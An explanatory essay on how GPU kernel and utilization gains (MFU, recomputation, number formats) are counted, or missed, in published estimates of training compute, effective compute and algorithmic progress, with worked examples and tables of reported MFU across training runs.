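# How kernel and systems efficiency is counted in estimates of effective compute and algorithmic progress

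## What are effective compute, algorithmic progress and hardware utilization?

Researchers who measure AI progress usually split it into growth in training compute and algorithmic progress. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain from algorithmic progress. It is roughly the training compute that the same result would have taken with the methods of an earlier reference year.

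Systems efficiency, the number of useful operations a developer gets from each hour of chip time, is hard to classify in this scheme. Making the same chips run the same model faster neither improves the chips nor reduces the arithmetic the model needs. Such gains are possible because chips in real training runs do far less arithmetic than their makers advertise.

### Kernels, and why chips fall short of their peak

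Large models train on accelerator chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU does its work by running small programs called kernels. *ThunderKittens* (2024), which presents a toolkit for writing kernels, explains that a kernel loads data from the chip's high-bandwidth memory, computes on it and writes the result back. For example, one kernel multiplies two matrices, and another normalizes a layer's outputs.

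A chip's advertised peak rate is the number of processors on it, multiplied by the operations each can finish per clock cycle and by the top clock speed. For NVIDIA's H100, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, multiply 132 processors by 4,096 operations per cycle and 1.83 billion cycles per second to get 989 trillion FLOP/s. A chip reaches its peak rate only if the matrix units of every processor are busy on every cycle.

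Memory often prevents this. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) describes two hardware limits on a kernel's speed: the arithmetic rate and the rate at which data arrives from memory. The number of operations the kernel performs per byte it loads determines which limit applies. Between NVIDIA's A100 and its successor, the H100, peak arithmetic rose about 3.2-fold (from 312 to 989 trillion FLOP/s), but memory bandwidth rose only from 2 to 3.35 terabytes per second. A kernel limited by memory bandwidth gets the smaller improvement. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure, accordingly lists the belief that doubling peak FLOP/s halves training time as a fallacy.

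Some of the waste comes from work dividing unevenly among processors. If a kernel splits into 133 blocks and the chip has 132 processors, the last block needs a second round, during which nearly the whole chip sits idle. Some comes from slower units on the chip. Tri Dao, whose laboratory publishes the widely used FlashAttention kernels, gives an example in his 2025 slides, *DSL for GPU Kernels & Automatic Kernel Authoring with LLMs*. In attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another, a B200 chip takes 512 cycles to multiply one pair of matrix blocks but 1,024 cycles to compute the accompanying exponentials. FlashAttention-4 partly avoids this delay by emulating exponentials in software and skipping 90% of a rescaling step.

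Communication between chips also affects utilization, since thousands of them have to exchange results during every training step. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a normalization kernel that occupied so many of each chip's processors that too few were left for the communication kernels meant to run alongside it. Switching to a different implementation of the same normalization cut the time per step by 10%.

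Finally, big clusters break. Beam's pretraining ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs and went through 103 recoveries, with a typical restart costing roughly an hour. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that survived into the finished model. (Reflection includes in the loss 1.7 days when it used the cluster for something else.)

### Measuring utilization

The standard measure of all this is model FLOP utilization, or MFU:

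MFU = (FLOP the model requires per token × tokens processed per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations the model requires. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from hardware FLOP utilization, which counts every operation the chips perform. The two differ mainly because of recomputation. Training runs data forward through the model and then runs error signals backward, and the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. When memory is short, the software discards those results and computes them again later. MFU leaves out these repeated operations because they keep the chips busy without adding anything to the model.

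When they trained a model with 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on 2,240 A100s, eliminating most of the recomputation raised MFU from 42.1% to 54.2% and made training 29% faster. Hardware FLOP utilization would have barely changed, from around 56% to around 55%, because it also counts the recomputed operations, and full recomputation adds about one operation for every three useful ones.

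The "GPU utilization" shown on ordinary monitoring tools has the same problem. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that it can stay high in memory-bound work while MFU drops. To diagnose a low MFU, *Piper* (2026), a paper on training large sparse models, splits it into the chips' efficiency while computing and the share of each step they spend computing. Faster matrix kernels raise the first factor, and overlapping communication with computation raises the second.

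The research group Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical MFU for large distributed runs in *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models. Some recent measurements are lower. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA found an average of about 20% over two weeks on a group of large internal clusters, though only around a fifth of the workloads there reported MFU. Beam's pretraining reached 21% in steady operation, or 18% when Reflection included the slow warm-up after each restart in the average.

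These figures can be unreliable because errors get into both the numerator and the denominator. Pedersen and colleagues found an error in the numerator for a 288-GPU job with a reported MFU of 54%, apparently one of the best in the fleet. The training software had misjudged the size of some of the model's layers, and the corrected figure was 18%. The denominator, the chip's peak rate, depends on the number format. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, so a recent NVIDIA chip's peak rate is roughly twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and four times as high in 4-bit. During one 6,144-GPU run, engineers at times switched from a mixture of formats to 16-bit alone. Throughput stayed about the same, but MFU rose because the peak rate in the denominator was lower.

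A rise in MFU therefore means faster training only when the peak rate in the formula stays fixed. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) keeps it fixed by dividing the throughput of 4-bit training by the 16-bit peak. The resulting number tracks speed but no longer shows how fully training uses the 4-bit hardware.

### Two ways to compute training compute

The first method counts operations from the model's design. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because each layer has to compute both how its own weights should change and what error signal to hand to the layer before it, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

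C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, N counts just the active ones.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × MFU

For OpenAI's ImageGPT, for instance, Epoch AI multiplies 2,500 days of V100 time by a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30% to get 8.1×10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, since outsiders usually have to guess the utilization. Developers may use either method under the EU's AI Act, basing estimates on hardware or on architecture, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

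Beam is one of the few recent models for which an outsider can run both calculations. It has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND is about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. The hardware calculation starts from 6,144 chips running for 21.9 days, each with a peak of 2.25×10¹⁵ FLOP/s. With 18% MFU during training steps and 77% of the time productive, that gives about 3.6×10²⁴ FLOP. The two estimates agree to within 10%, about as close as rounded inputs allow. Leaving out utilization would give 2.6×10²⁵ FLOP, roughly seven times too much. That would wrongly put the pretraining run above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, though the real figure is well below it.

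A better kernel does not change 6ND. If the developer trains the same model on the same data, MFU rises, training time falls, and the hardware formula gives the same total as before. Training compute rises only if the developer uses the saved time to train on more data or to train a larger model.

### Effective compute and the price of capability

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, give effective compute a formal definition. They start from a scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs, in which a model's prediction error falls as N and D grow. They then replace N and D with effective versions that grow each year even when the real ones stay put:

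N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the current year, Y₀ is the reference year, and α′ and β′ are the yearly rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute is actual compute times exp((α′ + β′)(Y − Y₀)). The exponential factor measures algorithmic progress and, by their estimate, doubles about every eight months.

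Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* uses a simpler form of the same idea, defining effective compute as training compute times the "compute efficiency gain". A developer with 10²⁵ FLOP and methods ten times as efficient as the reference has 10²⁶ effective FLOP. Better training data also counts toward the gain, so Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress". The gain can also vary with scale, so a statement about effective compute needs to specify a scale as well as a reference year. In one set of experiments the newsletter describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶.

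To bring in money, Dao writes an identity on one of his slides (with "intelligence" where this version has "capability"):

capability per dollar = capability per FLOP × FLOP per dollar

He labels the first factor "algorithm & data efficiency" and the second "hardware efficiency". Capability has no natural unit, so for bookkeeping it is easiest to read the first factor as effective FLOP per real FLOP. The second factor then splits again:

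FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP per dollar × utilization

Peak FLOP per dollar depends on chip design and prices. Utilization depends on the people who write kernels, divide the work among chips and keep the cluster running. Dao's label "hardware efficiency" covers both, although much of utilization comes from software.

### One speed-up and its possible owners

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for 100 days at 40% MFU. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run delivers about 3.5×10²⁵ FLOP. Now the developer's engineers write better kernels and MFU rises to 50%. The developer can use the improvement to train for longer than it otherwise could have, in effect, or to finish the same model sooner:

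| | Original run | Better kernels, same 100 days | Better kernels, same model and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFU | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Days | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Chip-days | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.5×10²⁵ | 4.3×10²⁵ | 3.5×10²⁵ |
| FLOP per chip-day | 3.5×10¹⁹ | 4.3×10¹⁹ | 4.3×10¹⁹ |

The size of the jump is realistic, given that Korthikanti and colleagues got 29% from a comparable change.

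The 1.25× can correctly be credited to compute, hardware efficiency or software progress, depending on what is measured. Someone who tracks training compute sees the total rise from 3.5 to 4.3×10²⁵ FLOP in the middle column and records it as growth in compute. Someone who tracks the price of computation sees each FLOP become 20% cheaper and, following Dao's label, calls that hardware efficiency. A research manager with a million chip-days gets a better model from new code alone and could reasonably call that software progress. In the last column, a database that records only FLOP and test scores would show no change, even though the same model now takes a fifth less chip time to train.

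A forecaster who multiplies a trend in compute by a trend in algorithmic progress will count the 1.25× gain twice if both trends include it, and miss it if neither does. Where the gain is counted also matters in takeoff models, which are mathematical models of how fast AI progresses once AI does much of the research. In these models, gains from AI-written kernels can feed back into further research. Crediting those gains to software can raise the estimated returns to software research, which determine whether progress accelerates.

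## Do published estimates of algorithmic progress include kernel and utilization gains?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress mostly exclude kernel and utilization gains. Nearly all of them measure how many training FLOP a given result takes, and a kernel that does the same arithmetic faster doesn't change that number. Some systems gains probably enter the estimates indirectly, because researchers sometimes have to infer FLOP from chip time and because faster software changes which models developers train. The size of this effect is hard to determine, but the estimates are so uncertain that it would rarely move one outside its error bars.

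### Counting operations in image classifiers

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much computation it takes to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They trained later architectures until each reached AlexNet's accuracy, then multiplied the operations per training image by the number of images per pass through the dataset and the number of passes. By 2019 the computation required had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months.

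None of the three numbers measures running time. The most efficient model, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, which together account for the whole 44×. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that 44× might be too low, partly because it omits gains from better GPU kernels, higher GPU utilization and lower-precision arithmetic.

The FLOP required to match the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 fell about 10-fold in four years. In DawnBench, a public contest, entrants cut the dollar cost of reaching that accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. This difference suggests that FLOP counts can miss large gains, but the dollar figure combines better algorithms, newer chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilization, so it can't show how much came from kernels.

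Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used statistics instead of retraining. They collected published ImageNet results and fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on effective data and effective compute, with effective compute (in logarithms) given by:

α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(FLOP)

The doubling time is how long the year term takes to add as much as doubling FLOP would. In years, it equals ln 2 × α_compute ÷ α_year. The fitted values, α_compute = 0.154 and α_year = 0.159, give about 8 months. Averaging over resampled versions of the data gives 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

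Erdil and Besiroglu, like Hernandez and Brown, measure training compute in FLOP, and AlexNet needs the same operations per image whichever library runs it. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless argue that their method captures improvements in cuBLAS and cuDNN, NVIDIA's libraries of ready-made kernels. They say Hernandez and Brown might miss these improvements because retraining an old model on modern software gives it the benefit of modern kernels. That argument would be right if the two papers measured training time. Faster libraries can affect the FLOP-based figure only where Erdil and Besiroglu calculated a model's FLOP from its training time.

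### The language-model estimate, step by step

The standard figure for language models comes from Ho and colleagues, whose definition of effective compute appeared in the previous section. They start from a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss (its error in predicting text), and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as parameters (N) and data (D) grow. Substituting the effective N and D defined earlier makes both terms shrink over time as well:

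L = E + (A/N^α) × exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × exp(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

To fit this equation, Ho and colleagues gathered over 400 models tested on three standard text collections (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank). About 231 had the loss, publication date, N and D that the equation needs. They compared around 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version drops E, which the data cannot determine, and has an R² of about 0.91 on the held-out models.

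With the fitted constants, the natural log of effective parameters grows by α_year ÷ α = 0.004 ÷ 0.068, or about 0.06 a year, and that of effective data by β_year ÷ β = 0.036 ÷ 0.040 = 0.90. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add to 0.96, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 ÷ 0.96 = 0.72 years, a little under nine months. The median over resampled data is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The split between parameters and data is unreliable because small changes in the data being fitted can raise one rate and lower the other, while their sum stays fairly stable. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while actual compute grew roughly a million-fold.

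In their introduction, Ho and colleagues include software frameworks among algorithmic improvements, and they mention FlashAttention, which computes exactly the same attention as the standard method with less memory traffic. But their equation can't measure its effect directly. As with 6ND, a faster kernel changes the equation's inputs only if the developer uses the saved time for a bigger model or more data, and the equation then attributes the lower loss to scale.

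Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, came close to testing whether such estimates include kernel gains. They trained small GPT-2-style models for 50,000 steps with and without FlashAttention and calculated its compute-equivalent gain, a compute multiplier measured in FLOP. For a model with about 110 million parameters, FlashAttention cut training time from 484 to 320 minutes, but its compute-equivalent gain was 1.00. For a model with about 50 million parameters, it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes, and the gain was 1.06.

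They are less strict with sparse attention, which skips most pairs of words. They credit it with a gain of 4.8× to 7×, based on time per training step and measured speed-ups. Sparse attention saves operations as well as time, but a factor derived from timings isn't comparable with the 1× they give FlashAttention.

### Benchmarks, ablations and prices

More recent estimates use benchmark scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. It models each score as an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The paper builds this scale without using compute or time, and only then uses compute data to estimate how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls. Epoch AI lists the paper's main result as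 6× a year, and the results of two alternative methods as 10× and 20×.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method. For each of several levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given level falls 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold on a weighted average. Individual lines range from 2× to about 30,000× a year, which one commenter took as a sign that the method is unreliable. Scher's overall guess is 20× a year. This rate is for matching a capability that someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first, partly because followers can train on a stronger model's output.

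*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete at a given reliability, in human working time. The paper models time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms. Epoch AI lists its rate of algorithmic progress as 3× a year.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead ran ablation experiments, removing innovations from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how many more FLOP the model then needed to reach the same loss. They counted FLOP with a profiler, which tallies the operations a program performs. They note that FlashAttention saves time and energy without changing FLOP counts, so their method leaves out those savings.

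Estimates based on prices can include kernel and utilization gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which estimates algorithmic progress at around 3× a year from the falling price of AI after dividing out the falling price of hardware. This removes the effect of cheaper chips but not of better use of them, so a kernel that lets a provider serve the same model on fewer chips, and charge less for it, counts as algorithmic progress. The result nearly matches the FLOP-based figure of Ho and colleagues, but the two measure different things.

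The table gives every rate as the factor by which the resource needed for a fixed result falls each year.

| Estimate | Rate per year | Interval | Resource | Does a pure speed-up register? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7× | None given | FLOP, counted | No |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5× | 1.4–10× | FLOP, counted or inferred from chip time | Only where they inferred FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3×, later widened to 1.5–64× | Parameters and data | Not directly |
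| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2–50× | Estimated training FLOP | Only through errors in the FLOP estimates |
| Scher | 16× (median); 20× (overall guess) | 2–200× (80%, for the guess) | Estimated training FLOP | Only through errors in the FLOP estimates |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 2–40× | Estimated training compute | Only through errors in the compute estimates |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× at the largest scales | 1.8–2.6× if a key exponent gap is off by 25% | FLOP, measured | No |
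| Price-based estimate | 3× | Not quoted | Money, after hardware prices | Yes |

Epoch AI reports the wider interval for Ho and colleagues, which comes from a recalculation with updated data, but even that interval may be too narrow. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers don't choose their datasets at random. Those with the most data may also have the best algorithms, so a fit to published models can misjudge how much data helps by itself. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed suggest that the data exponent of about 0.04 is much too low. Because that exponent is in the denominator of the estimated rate of progress, a value that is too low inflates the estimate. Whitfill's first-pass correction is that Ho and colleagues overstate progress about ninefold. Dividing their exponential growth rate by nine turns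 2.7× a year into roughly 1.1×. With uncertainty this large, a 25% kernel improvement would be hard to notice even if the estimate included all of it.

### How systems gains get in anyway

Kernel gains can enter these estimates by lengthening a model's context, the preceding text it can use to predict the next word. More context lowers the loss. FlashAttention computes attention in chunks instead of moving the whole attention matrix in and out of slow memory, and Sanderson and colleagues estimate that this increases usable text length about fourfold. When a developer uses the longer context, the loss falls while parameter count (N) and dataset size (D) stay the same. In Ho and colleagues' equation, only the passage of time can then account for the drop, and they treat that effect as algorithmic progress.

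Ho and colleagues did not control for context length. They roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts may have been 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. If their measured progress includes all of that effect, removing it would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to between 9 and 21 months.

Kernels account for only part of this gain, because FlashAttention appeared in 2022, near the end of a dataset that runs from 2012 to 2023. Another part is extra arithmetic rather than efficiency. The 6ND formula omits the attention work that grows with the square of the text's length, so it undercounts the arithmetic in long-context models.

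Repeated passes through the data leave a similar gap. Ho and colleagues define D as the size of the dataset, so a developer who uses faster kernels to make more passes over the same text can lower the loss without raising D. They checked whether repetition matters and found broadly the same rate of algorithmic progress.

Assumed utilization is a more direct route, since the hardware formula for training compute needs an MFU that outsiders usually have to guess. Erdil and Besiroglu often used 30% when they had nothing better. If the guess is wrong, the FLOP figure is wrong by the same factor, and comparing two models gives:

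measured progress = true progress × (later MFU ÷ earlier MFU) × (earlier guess ÷ later guess)

If an analyst assumes the same utilization for every model, the last factor is 1, and any real growth in utilization shows up as measured algorithmic progress. Although the analyst calls the resource FLOP, the comparison is of chip time, adjusted for the chips' peak speed.

For example, suppose two models reach the same accuracy three years apart, and both need 1.7×10²³ FLOP, so algorithms have not improved. Both developers use chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but the later developer has much better kernels.

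| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-days | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Actual MFU | 20% | 40% |
| Actual training compute (FLOP) | 1.7×10²³ | 1.7×10²³ |
| Training compute inferred with 30% MFU (FLOP) | 2.6×10²³ | 1.3×10²³ |

The analyst reports a twofold algorithmic gain over three years, or 26% a year, even though algorithms did not improve. If algorithms had improved 3× a year, the true gain would be 27×, but the analyst would find 54×, or 3.8× a year.

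The error can also go the other way. An outsider who assumed 30% MFU for the whole of Beam's pretraining would get 7.9×10²⁴ FLOP instead of about 3.3×10²⁴, and Beam would look less than half as efficient as it is. The bias could have inflated or deflated estimates of algorithmic progress overall, depending on how real utilization has changed. Ignoring number formats adds another error, since applying a 16-bit peak and the usual 30% MFU to a run sped up by 8-bit arithmetic will tend to make the inferred FLOP too low.

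Hernandez and Brown, Ho and colleagues (2024), and Gundlach and colleagues don't infer FLOP from chip time, so this problem doesn't affect their estimates. It affects only some of Erdil and Besiroglu's data, because they mainly counted operations from each model's architecture. It is more likely to affect the benchmark-based estimates, because developers of recent models often don't disclose enough for others to count operations. Scher uses only the compute figures rated "confident" or "likely" in Epoch AI's database, but still considers the methods behind such estimates shaky.

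Researchers sometimes compare GPU-hours instead of estimating FLOP. Sanderson and colleagues report a compute-equivalent gain of about 11× from comparing DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million and performed similarly or worse. They define the gain as a ratio of FLOP, however, and caution that the two developers used different GPUs. GPU-hours alone can't show how much of the ratio comes from differences in hardware and utilization. Counting operations from the published sizes of the models and their datasets gives nearly the same ratio, so those differences seem to have had little effect here.

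Developers also choose architectures partly because they run fast. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time, while a transformer processes all the words of a passage together, in big matrix multiplications that GPUs handle well. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that newer architectures may scale well partly because they rely so heavily on optimized matrix multiplication. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer also needs 7.2 times fewer FLOP than earlier architectures (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). A FLOP count attributes that whole saving to the architecture, even though developers might never have trained transformers at large scale without fast matrix kernels. There is no separate kernel contribution to subtract here, because the systems work influenced which algorithm people adopted. An architecture that needs a few more operations but runs much faster would also look worse in a FLOP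 count.

### Most of the measured gain depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues found surprisingly little of the steady supply of small, widely shared improvements that an annual rate of algorithmic progress suggests. Most of the individual changes they tested, such as newer activation functions and better normalization, improved efficiency by less than 2×. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that a modern transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at small scale, but the changes gained only 7.9× when tested in combination, so they partly overlap. Adding generous estimates from other papers for better data, tokenizers (the software that splits text into units) and mixture-of-experts models brings the total to about 76×, which is nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000×.

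They then trained models of different sizes and found that the missing gain depends on scale. The transformer's loss falls faster with compute than the LSTM's, with power-law exponents of 0.093 and 0.067. Its advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run, as in the example from Epoch AI's newsletter, which came from an earlier version of this study. By contrast, a transformer without the post-2017 changes they tested scales almost exactly like a modern one.

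Extrapolated to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023, the total comes to about 3,360×:

- 352× from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7× from "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data
- 2.6× from everything that works equally well at any scale

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the gain. The total depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformers in the experiments had only about 29 million parameters. If the difference between the two exponents is off by 25%, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves pinned to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. These two changes still make up most of the gain across that range, so I would trust that split more than the total.

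The annual rate of algorithmic progress can depend on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, but nothing from year to year relative to an ordinary transformer, over which its advantage stays at 2×. Developers could therefore have kept recording rapid algorithmic progress by training bigger models with the same methods.

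It also means that better kernels can indirectly raise estimates of algorithmic progress. With these exponents, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows roughly as compute to the power 0.39. If better kernels let a developer put 25% more FLOP into a run, that advantage rises by about 9%. An analyst who uses the LSTM as the reference would count the 25% as compute growth and the 9% as algorithmic progress, even though the developer changed only the kernels.

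The small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues could test have little combined effect, and multiplying their separate gains overstates even that. This weakens the view that algorithmic progress comes from many small improvements. A gap of 6.5× remains between their total of 3,360× and the 22,000× of Ho and colleagues, and it may come from better data, tokenizers, errors in the exponents or a long tail of untested innovations. Both totals measure savings in FLOP, so kernel work, though it also consists of many small gains, could help fill the gap only indirectly, such as through longer context.

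## Do the gains appear in figures for compute and hardware growth?

Kernel and utilization gains appear in figures for training compute, where they look like extra FLOP, but not in figures for hardware price-performance, which use the chips' advertised peak rates. This has made little difference to either kind of figure, because reported MFU in large training runs has shown no lasting rise since 2020. MFU would probably have fallen without continued software improvements.

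Price-performance is a chip's peak rate divided by its price, so MFU does not affect it. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023 (90% interval 36% to 66%). The estimate uses the performance listed on each chip's specification sheet, and Epoch AI warns that performance on a real workload can differ substantially. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses theoretical peaks.

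The series treat number formats differently. Our World in Data uses 32-bit peak performance throughout, which excludes any gain from training in shorter number formats. Epoch AI's price-performance figure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score in both formats. Epoch AI's database of models counts one operation as one FLOP in any format.

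Suppose a developer trains in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% MFU, with a fixed number of chips and days. It could write better kernels that raise MFU to 50%, or switch to 8-bit arithmetic and process 30% more tokens per second. The table shows how each change would affect the figures:

| Figure | Better kernels | Switch to 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.25× | 1.3× |
| Chip speed (peak rate in the format used) | No change | 2× |
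| MFU against that peak | 40% → 50% | 40% → 26% |
| Price-performance, adjusted for bits | No change | No change |

Better kernels raise *estimated* training compute only if outsiders can see the improvement. When a developer doesn't report its utilization, Epoch AI guesses it from comparable models from around the same time. Any estimate based on hardware then misses an unreported gain, although an estimate that counts operations from the model's size and data would include it. Epoch AI can still rate a figure based on such a guess "confident", because that rating allows for a threefold error in either direction.

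### How Epoch AI divides up compute growth

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. It attributes the growth to more chips, longer training runs and better processors, and leaves out utilization.

The detailed split comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis of 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest by training compute at release. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to each factor and calculated the factor's share of growth as the logarithm of its yearly growth divided by the sum of the logarithms for all factors. The shares below use the median growth rates, and the ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

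| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Chip speed | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | |

The three rates multiply to only about 3.6× a year because the data for each factor come from a somewhat different set of models. For the models where all three factors are known, the product grew 4.27× a year, close to the direct measurement.

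Epoch AI also looked for a trend in utilization but had figures for only 22 models. It estimated growth of 1.1× a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2), which would account for about 7% of compute growth. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence and omits utilization from the main analysis because the sample and the effect are both small. At that rate, utilization would grow about 1.8× over six years. Training compute for the five largest language models grew about 10,000-fold over roughly the same period, so the utilization trend would be very hard to detect in total compute.

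The chip-speed factor includes some gains from software. Epoch AI uses the peak rate for the number format in which each model was trained, so a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic appears to have chips twice as fast. Part of that gain comes from writing 8-bit kernels and keeping training stable with less precise numbers. The decomposition also omits utilization, so it doesn't capture the fall in MFU that usually comes with the switch, as in the example above.

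Longer training runs may soon stop adding to compute growth. In a later analysis of 38 language models, Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. If compute growth slows as a result, even a small trend in utilization would account for a larger share of the remaining growth.

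### Reported utilization since GPT-3

A commenter on Steven Byrnes's post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that MFU in large runs "has barely changed", varying less than twofold over six years. The commenter cites five results, for Megatron-LM, PaLM, Llama 3.1, MegaScale and Llama 4. The list omits GPT-3 and ends in 2025.

The table also includes some smaller and more recent runs. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, measured MFU on a 128-GPU cluster. *Mecellem Models* (2026) measured it while further training two small models for Turkish legal text. The table also lists Reflection's Beam and calculated values for GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3.

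Every MFU in the table is measured against the chip's 16-bit peak. The last column is MFU times that peak, which is each chip's useful throughput in trillion FLOP/s.

| Run | Year | Chips | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | MFU | Delivered per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 V100 | 125 | 30% | 38 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10,000 V100s | 125 | 20% (calculated) | 25 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4s | 275 | 46% | 127 |
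| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,000 A100s | 312 | 55% | 172 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 989 | 38–43% | 376–425 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 989 | 33% (calculated) | 330 |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 989 | 39% | 386 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 2025 | 128 H100s | 989 | 56% | 558 |
| *Mecellem Models* | 2026 | Up to 400 H100s | 989 | 19–21% | 185–205 |
| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 2,250 | 21% | 473 |

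GPT-3's MFU is its 3.14×10²³ training FLOP divided by the FLOP that 10,000 V100s could have done at peak in 14.8 days. For DeepSeek-V3, the 6ND formula gives 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP from 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, spread over 2.8 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 were trained in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the H100 and H800 have twice the peak rate they have for 16-bit. Measured against the 8-bit peak, MFU would be about 17% for DeepSeek-V3 and about 20% for Llama 4.

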